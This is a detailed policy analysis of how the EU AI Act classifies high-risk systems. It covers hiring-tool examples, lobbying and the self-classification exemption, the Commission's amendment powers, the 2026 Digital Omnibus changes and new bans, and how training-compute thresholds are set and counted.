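Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool from a software firm and receives 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. The tool reads each CV, scores the applicant's predicted suitability from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top 20.

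Article 6(2) applies to hiring software because point 4 of Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. Article 6(1) does not apply, because the software is neither a product under the Annex I laws nor a safety component of one.

The tool is high-risk under the profiling rule because its score predicts how well a person would do the job, and this would hold even if the recruiter promised to read all 400 applications. The provider might argue that the tool only does preparatory work, since the recruiter makes the final choice. That argument is weak even without the profiling rule, because the recruiter may never open the other 380 CVs.

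Suppose the firm sells a simpler version that copies each applicant's education and previous jobs into a standard table and flags duplicate applications. This version fits the condition for narrow procedural tasks, and it does not evaluate applicants by scoring, ranking or hiding them. The provider can treat it as not high-risk if it writes down its reasons and registers the tool.

A third version is harder to classify. It looks for a forklift licence in each CV and hides applicants who do not seem to have one. Holding a licence is a fact, not a prediction, so the provider could argue that this is not profiling, and the task is certainly narrow. But if the tool misreads a badly scanned certificate, it excludes a qualified applicant. It is hard to claim that this does not materially influence the outcome, and a cautious provider would treat the tool as high-risk.

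Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, all three versions would probably have been high-risk. The Council would probably have exempted the formatting tool as purely accessory. Parliament would have required the tool's provider to notify an authority first. The exception reduced over-inclusion, but its test is harder to apply than "used for recruitment".

### What OpenAI asked for and what changed

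TIME used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about some of the lobbying over the list (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). They include a seven-page paper that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022.

OpenAI worried that the law would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use the model, which preceded ChatGPT, for high-risk purposes. It also wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified generative AI as high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work.

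OpenAI argued that using AI to draft job descriptions, or to draft exam questions for a person to select from, should not count as high-risk. It also wanted providers to be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons without a potentially lengthy new assessment.

Several later texts matched what OpenAI had wanted. Parliament's June 2023 version did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave the developers of "foundation models" a shorter set of duties instead. It also dropped the amendment on human-like output. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

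The documents show what OpenAI requested and when, but not that its paper caused the changes. Perrigo quotes no official who credits the paper, and other companies were lobbying too. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on firms that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

Each change also has other possible explanations. The entry on human-like output seems to have come from Parliament's lead negotiators, whose first draft added systems that could write news or scientific articles, according to Agence Europe's *Tudorache Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk*. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then showed how many ordinary uses such an entry would cover. Parliament's separate category for foundation models gave it another way to regulate those models, although OpenAI told TIME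 that it had also supported that category.

The exception for minor tasks has a precedent in the 2020 White Paper, which excluded harmless uses in risky sectors more than two years before OpenAI wrote to officials. The Council adopted its "purely accessory" wording three months after OpenAI's paper arrived. That timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the wording, but also with governments reaching the same view by themselves.

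OpenAI's success on general-purpose systems may also prove only partial. In May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for guidelines, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads one paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently rules those purposes out. Excluding them in the terms of service may not be enough if the provider also advertises its chatbot to recruiters.

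### The dispute over self-classification

On 7 September 2023 more than 115 civil society groups asked members of Parliament to remove the exception and restore the Commission's wording. EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change. OpenAI's requests about job descriptions and exam questions fit that account, but OpenAI asked to spare only those two uses, which is narrower than a general exception. The presidency's September note shows that Parliament's own negotiators wanted to give providers more freedom, but not who, if anyone, had persuaded them.

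The groups' main objection was that the company subject to the law would decide by itself whether the law applied (AlgorithmWatch, *Statement with 118 organizations*, another copy of the appeal). According to Access Now's *Joint statement*, unscrupulous developers could then skip the Act's basic safety requirements, which would put responsible competitors at a disadvantage.

The exception makes it much harder for outsiders to check a firm's judgement about whether the law covers it, although its defenders can point out that firms always have to make that judgement first. Even under the Commission's proposal, a software company would have had to work out whether its product was for recruitment, but an outsider can often check that from an advertisement. Whether a task is "preparatory" or an output "materially" influences a decision depends on how the system works and how customers use it.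 Bommasani and colleagues warned that companies in New York could decide for themselves whether a rule covered them, and that warning applies here too.

Press reports in October 2023 described an opinion from Parliament's Legal Service that also criticised the exemption conditions. Alexander Schmalenberger requested the document, and *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) gives Parliament's reply. It said the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper, dated 13 October, on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. The leading members of Parliament largely kept the conditions anyway, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, a summary of the press reports.

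The campaigners did not get the exception removed. The final text contains safeguards they could welcome, such as the profiling rule, but that rule should not be credited to their September appeal, because the Council's 2022 version already stated that profiling should not typically count as accessory.

The final Act has weaker checks on exemptions than Parliament's version. Parliament would have required providers to notify an authority when they exempted a system, given the authority three months to object, and fined providers that misclassified a system and released it before that deadline. The Act relies instead on checks after release. National authorities can re-examine an exempted system and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. Authorities therefore don't have to review notices about simple systems such as formatting tools, but they may discover a misclassified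 system only after it has been used to reject people.

Critics from opposite sides remained dissatisfied. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter, argues that the law delegates critical regulatory tasks to providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". The technology industry association CCIA promoted a 2024 study by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, which found too little empirical evidence behind the high-risk classification and attributed many of the Act's provisions to rushed political compromises. Both complaints could be right, since legislators could have listed some uses without good evidence of danger and also let the exception cover some dangerous systems.

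The EU database is meant to help authorities find systems that escape the high-risk rules. But providers register their own systems, and only if they accept that those systems fall under Annex III, whether they then treat them as high-risk or claim the exception. A firm that decides its hiring tool is not for recruitment, and calls it "workforce analytics", does not register it.

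## How the EU list can be amended, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The legislators who wrote Annex III expected it to go out of date, so they gave the European Commission limited powers to update it without a new law. The Commission seems not to have used those powers so far. The 2026 changes came instead from the Commission's draft guidelines and from the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council passed as ordinary legislation.

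### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission amends the list by adopting delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Omnibus did not change the tests for amending the list.

| Change | Who can make it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a use within the eight areas (Article 7(1)) | Commission | The risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
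| Remove a use (Article 7(3)) | Commission | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removal does not lower the overall level of protection |
| Add or modify a condition for exemption (Article 6(6)) | Commission | Concrete and reliable evidence that the list catches systems without significant risk |
| Delete a condition for exemption (Article 6(7)) | Commission, which must act if the test is met | Concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is needed to maintain protection |
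| Add a ninth area to Annex III | Parliament and Council | Ordinary legislation |
| Add or drop a product law in Annex I | Parliament and Council | Ordinary legislation |

Suppose the Commission wanted to add AI that prices home insurance. Annex III covers life and health insurance under essential services, and home insurance arguably belongs there too. The Commission would have to show that the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria for assessing this, including how widely people use the system, how much they depend on its output, whether they can reverse the result and whether it has already caused harm.

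AI companions would be harder to add because a chatbot that acts as a friend to a lonely teenager does not obviously fit any of the eight areas. The Commission would probably need new legislation to list it, however strong the evidence of harm. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts, discussed AI companions in November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

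Article 7(1) does not specify which listed use a new one must match in risk. If matching the least risky is enough, every low-risk entry makes the next one easier to add. Removing a use is harder, because the Commission must find that it "no longer" poses a significant risk. That wording suggests that something must have changed since 2024, which would not help a company that thinks its product should never have been listed. Like the American list of critical infrastructure sectors, Annex III is probably easier to lengthen than to shorten.

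The Commission can also change the exemption for minor tasks without changing the list. For example, if it had good evidence that a harmless kind of scheduling software met none of the four conditions in Article 6(3), it could add a fifth. Under Article 6(8), any such change must not lower the overall level of protection and must be consistent with changes to the list.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The powers over Annex III and the exemption run for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renew automatically unless either institution opposes renewal. The same procedure governs the Commission's power to change the compute threshold for general-purpose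 models.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to add areas to Annex III or extend existing ones. The Commission does not have to amend Annex III after these reviews.

None of these powers appears to have been used by early December 2026. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe them without mentioning any delegated act, and Uuk's 24 November survey of developments reports none. There has been little occasion to use the powers, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet and no authority has experience enforcing them.

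### How guidelines move the boundary

The Commission's guidelines cannot add a use to Annex III, and they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a company deciding whether its product is high-risk will probably read the guidelines first, as will the national authority that checks the company's answer. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation was due to run until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

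The draft makes the exemption for minor tasks clearer but harder to obtain. A provider that meets one of the four conditions does not have to prove separately that its system is harmless, but the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that judgement could affect the decision.

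The hiring tool that looks for a forklift licence and hides applicants who seem not to have one is similar to the draft's example about visa files. The draft allows a system to scan, index and file those documents only if it does not filter out or hide any, so the hiring tool would probably fail that test.

The exemption for preparatory tasks has a similar limit. A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can be exempt, because it provides general information. If it recommends what to do about a particular claimant, it takes part in the assessment, so its task is no longer preparatory.

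A developer could try to exploit the exemption by splitting a recruitment system into small modules that each extract, sort or compare something and look harmless on their own. Under the draft, the Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions. Building a recruitment system this way is plausible in 2026 but was much less common when legislators agreed on the exemption.

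Other passages in the draft narrow the high-risk category. Credit scoring is high-risk when it concerns a person, but if a bank assesses the owner of an incorporated company for a loan to the company, the draft treats the company as the borrower and excludes the system. An accounting firm's AI for detecting money laundering is not a law enforcement system, because the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations and not on behalf of the police.

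For AI in products, the definition of a safety component matters most. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

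The second condition for product AI is that the product needs an outside assessment, which the draft defines broadly. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products only if they follow official technical standards. Under the draft, AI in those products, such as toys, can still be high-risk even if the manufacturer certifies the product itself and no outside body examines it.

The reach of the list depends partly on these readings, which no legislature has approved. The Commission could change any of them in the final version, and could change them again in later versions without a vote. A court could also reject them.

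### From a request for delay to a new law

Companies had been asking for a delay since at least June 2025, when CCIA, whose members include American technology firms such as Google and Apple, urged EU leaders to pause the Act. In early July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause the next day. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP thought a delay was not enough and called for the rules to be revised.

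Manufacturers also complained of double regulation. Machinery makers, represented by associations such as Germany's VDMA, already had to comply with a detailed safety law and did not want to prove the same things again under the AI Act. The medical technology industry made a similar argument.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It would have started the high-risk duties only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. It would also have ended the duty to register systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The proposal's title listed only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law as the laws to be amended, and the machinery regulation was added later.

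In November 2025, before the plan was published, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions objected to the wider package of digital reforms, which also covered data protection law, as a rollback of fundamental rights. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of simplification but advised against ending registration, saying this would make it harder to hold providers of exempted systems to account.

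Annex I was the hardest part to settle. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party was the main advocate of leaving AI in products to sector-specific laws, while Social Democrats and Greens were warier. According to a legal briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected to finish in late April 2026, but disagreements over Annex I delayed them. The deal they reached on 7 May moved machinery out of the main regime but left the other product laws where they were.

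The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, replacing the amendments it had passed on 26 March. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The law took effect six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

Industry got part of what it had asked for. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, rather than the two years requested in the open letter, and did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. As with OpenAI's lobbying over the original Act, this does not prove that the companies caused the change. The Commission said the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were late, which would have been a problem even without lobbying.

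### What moving machinery does in practice

Annex I has two sections. AI in products covered by a Section A law must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as the product law. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to AI in products covered by Section B, which now includes machinery as well as cars, aircraft and trains. The EU instead writes matching requirements into each sector's own rules.

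One of the Commission's examples is an AI camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, the system would have had to meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and the robot's maker would also have had to comply with the machinery regulation. After the move, the system is still classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly.

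The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious accidents. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* requires a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

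If all this happens as planned, the robot's maker will face much the same demands as before, from the same date as makers of other products, but under one law. The main risk is that the AI requirements are late or blocked, because they now depend on the Commission finishing its work and on neither Parliament nor the Council objecting within two months, or four if one of them extends the period. Had machinery stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have started in August 2028 without any further decision. If the delegated acts came late, the robot would still have to meet the machinery regulation's general safety requirements, but the specific ones for AI would be missing.

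Some duties may also disappear in the transfer. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign trained people to oversee them, and requires employers to tell workers before introducing such a system. These duties no longer apply to AI in machinery, and they are not among the provisions that the Commission must copy. Workplace safety law may cover some of them, although it was not written with AI in mind. The new requirements are also for "health and safety", while the AI Act protects fundamental rights too. This difference probably matters little for a robot arm but could matter for a machine that records and analyses the people working around it.

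Products covered by the eleven laws left in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, may get some of the same relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. A lift controller could therefore still be classified as a high-risk AI system but be subject to fewer duties under the AI Act.

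In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a separate reform of medical device rules. The Omnibus left them in Section A.

### A tighter definition of safety component

The Omnibus kept both parts of the old definition, the safety function and the dangerous failure. It added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety of persons or property. The Commission had interpreted the old definition in almost the same words in its draft guidelines, published twelve days after the May deal. Because the wording is now in the law, a court cannot simply disregard it as the Commission's opinion.

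Three new paragraphs in Article 6 also adjust the boundary. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion if the system's failure "would endanger health and safety". For example, AI that tunes a gas appliance is still a safety component if a fault would release dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide.

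Article 6(1b) may differ from the old law because it does not mention property, although the general definition still does. Suppose an AI system tunes an industrial boiler for efficiency, and a fault could ruin the boiler but not hurt anyone. The general definition seems to include this system, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it. A court could avoid the conflict by reading "safety" to include the safety of property, but a manufacturer can now reasonably argue that the system is excluded.

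Under Article 6(1c), a product's need for an outside assessment no longer counts towards making its AI high-risk if the reasons for the assessment are unrelated to health and safety. A smart thermostat, for example, might need one only because its radio could interfere with other equipment. This exclusion seems easier to justify than the one for property, since radio interference has little to do with whether the AI is dangerous.

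These changes also affect critical infrastructure, because point 2 of Annex III relies on the same definition, even though the Omnibus left the wording of the list unchanged. It was already doubtful whether point 2 covered an electricity company's demand forecasting system. The company could now argue that forecasting is performance optimisation and therefore excluded. An authority could answer that a badly wrong forecast on a freezing night would endanger people, which would bring the system back in under Article 6(1b).

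### Two new bans

The Omnibus narrowed the rules for products but also added two banned practices. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Legislators added them to fill a gap that became obvious around the turn of the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children.

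The law bans outright any app advertised for undressing people in photographs. General-purpose image generators are a harder case, since nearly all of them could do this if their developers did nothing to stop it. The law bans one only if the prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Possible measures include filtering the output, training the model to refuse and removing harmful images from the training data.

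An image generator without good safeguards can thus be banned while one with identical capabilities and good safeguards is not. This approach matches the danger more closely than a list of uses would, but it brings back the problem of vague standards, because developers and regulators may disagree about what is "adequate", especially when users keep finding ways around the filters. For users, the ban depends on purpose. Someone who sets out to produce an illegal image breaks this rule even if the system is well protected, but someone who produces one by accident does not.

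The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, or nudes of people who cannot be identified. It also does not cover edits that leave an existing image no more revealing or explicit, such as changing the background. The ban on child sexual abuse material exempts activity that national law permits, for example when investigators need it for criminal proceedings or testers are checking whether a model's safeguards work.

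### A delay with permanent effects

The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Banks, whose credit scoring is on the list, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The list did not get shorter, so the delay looks like a purely temporary concession.

Article 111(2) exempts most systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus tied it to the new starting dates. According to a recital, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so the provider can keep selling copies.

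Suppose a software firm launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk duties from its first day. Under the new dates, the firm can keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives the firm a reason to launch in November instead of January. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

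How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI software often. Replacing the underlying model might well qualify, but correcting an error in a menu would not. If authorities interpret the term broadly, most exempted systems could lose the exemption fairly soon. If they interpret it narrowly, the 16-month delay would leave some hiring and credit-scoring tools permanently unregulated, and firms would have an incentive not to improve them.

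The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Its only change to that chapter was to Article 56(6), on codes of practice, where it removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. The duties that companies had wanted to pause in 2025 were in use by November 2026, when the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk.

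### Simplification or weakening

Supporters of the Omnibus say it repairs rules that were not ready. They argue that a machine builder gains nothing from proving the same safety feature under two laws, and that a radio does not make a thermostat dangerous. The text gives this view some support, since it removed no use from Annex III, added two bans, and required the replacement rules for machinery to be as protective as those they replace. It also kept providers' duty to register the systems they exempt, which the Commission had proposed to end.

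Critics see the 2026 amendment as the start of a retreat. Providers that consider their systems exempt must still register them, but no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons. The public database will show which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but the provider has to explain its reasoning only to authorities that ask. Critics who already disliked letting providers classify their own systems think this makes the arrangement worse. Moving machinery out of Section A also gives every other industry listed there a precedent to cite.

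The argument that the amendment weakened the law is stronger for the delay than for the new definition of a safety component. The new definition probably removes few systems that could hurt anyone. The delay lets listed systems keep entering the market without safeguards, and some may never have to add them. It is fair to argue for some delay on the grounds that the duties would not have protected people much without standards or working authorities, but this does not explain why systems launched during the delay should stay exempt after it ends.

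Critics have since turned to enforcement. In an open letter in November 2026, groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain, along with two members of Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules for frontier models in full, including by imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their own models, such as the amount of compute used.

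## How compute thresholds are set and counted

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States chose training compute as a numerical trigger for general-purpose AI models. They had to pick a value, and officials have to decide which computation counts towards it, so the trigger still depends on judgement, even if a number looks harder to dispute than a phrase such as "preparatory task".

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

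*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as the measure. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator can use it to require protection against theft while a model is still in training. Companies have their own reasons to estimate carefully, since a large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips.

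Compute is also easy to calculate and fairly hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to make a model score badly on one test without making it much less capable, but training it with less compute and the same methods would make it weaker. Cloud companies could in principle confirm the figure from usage records without seeing the developer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that in practice governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

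Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to risk. That relationship depends on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed in past models. As developers use more compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly predictable rate. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links (from compute to error, from error to capability and from capability to risk) are loose, and the looseness accumulates. If each link had a correlation of 0.9 and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a good measure of the link from capability to risk.

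### Working out the figure for two models

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the developer trains it on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

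Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December, after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation uses the smaller number:

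6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about 18 times the correct figure, and would move the model from well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk to well above it.

| Threshold | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model: 10^23 | Above | Above |
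| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk: 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Executive Order 14110, general threshold: 10^26 | Below | Below |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): 10^26 and $100 million | Below | Below |

DeepSeek-V3 beat the Llama model on many standard tests with less than a tenth of the compute. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers can reach frontier capability with less compute. It concludes that the EU should adjust its threshold over time and add measures of capability.

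Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips at 40% of full speed would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

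President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was meant for future models. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

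The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Specialised biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed them. By an outside estimate, one model already exceeded the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute works well as a trigger in biology, because data quality matters more there and many more laboratories can afford the training. Coverage also depends on the word "primarily". A model trained with 10^24 operations would have been covered if 60% of its data was DNA sequences, but probably not if 40% was.

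The EU's threshold was harder to negotiate. The Commission's 2021 proposal was built around uses of AI. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the arrival of ChatGPT led lawmakers to add separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, and proposed that developers commit to codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They argued that untested rules would hold back European innovation. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Mistral had publicly argued against regulating the models themselves.

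The three governments lost the main argument, since the December deal included binding duties for all general-purpose models. But it kept the heaviest duties for a top tier, which models were presumed to enter at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The Commission said at the time that this tier covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler listed one model with an officially reported figure above the threshold, Inflection-2, and a few more that outsiders estimated to be above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

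When negotiators settled on the compute threshold, neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was known to have trained a model that exceeded it. This fits the suspicion that they chose the threshold to spare European companies, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that they set it just below the best models of the time. The Act's wording favours the second explanation, since it defines the relevant capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

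Heim and Koessler treat the two figures as different choices about which models to watch. In 2024 a threshold of 10^25 covered models at the frontier, while 10^26 covered only models beyond it, whose abilities nobody could yet predict. A threshold of 10^24 would have left a wider margin of safety but burdened the developers of many models that probably posed little risk. They also say that the risk from models of any given size was very uncertain. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold, so both are better understood as guesses about where to start looking for risk.

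### California's bill and the veto

SB 1047 also used 10^26 operations, but a model had to cost more than $100 million to train as well. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips. At that price, the bill would have applied only to models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. This effective threshold would have risen further as chips became cheaper. The bill also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

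The bill would have required developers of covered models to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. In his veto message of September 2024, Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill drew this category. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

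The first objection is an odd reason to reject a bill, since a legislature can extend a law that covers too few models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and the message may not give every reason for the veto. The expert group that Newsom commissioned that month viewed thresholds more favorably. Bommasani and colleagues call them "often imperfect but necessary tools". SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 figure and added a revenue test for the heaviest duties.

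### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used in training but leaves open much of how to count it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) tell developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The model in the table is invented.

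| Computation | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large body of data | 8 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 1 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including rejected samples | 2 | Yes |
| Safety testing | 0.5 | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | 1.5 | No |
| Training an older, larger model that the new one learned to imitate | 30 | No |

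The counted items add up to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it counted pre-training alone, the total would be 8 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. If it counted everything in the table, the total would be 4.3 × 10^25.

When a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data (training material written by another AI model) and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. But it need not count any of this if the data is publicly accessible, because the Commission thinks such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. Under that wording, the hypothetical developer could publish its synthetic dataset and lower its total to 9 × 10^24 without changing the model.

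The exception for distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another, is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the threshold, since a small model can gain much of a large one's ability this way. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights, by contrast, must count the compute used to produce them. There is a practical case for the exception, because a company that distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

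Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws were worked out for that stage, and that measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be a burden for little gain, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Yet they also report that such later improvements can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The count would barely reflect that effect even if it included the extra 1%. The argument that fine-tuning is too small to matter has weakened since 2024, as developers have begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

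Both approaches also leave out the computation that customers use when they run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds could fail entirely if a model below the threshold can match one above it by running longer on each problem. Counting customers' computation would be awkward, because a model's classification would then depend on how each customer used it.

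Developers must estimate their training compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Every operation counts as one, however precise the arithmetic, so training at lower precision does not reduce the count. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

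### When someone else modifies the model

Any later training by the original developer counts toward the same model's compute total. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model, and so legally responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was in the top tier, the modified one is too.

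For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on medical records with 10^22 operations would be far below that. If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into a top-tier model, it has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24. If Meta had kept its figures secret, the cutoff for anyone modifying Llama could have been just over a quarter as high.

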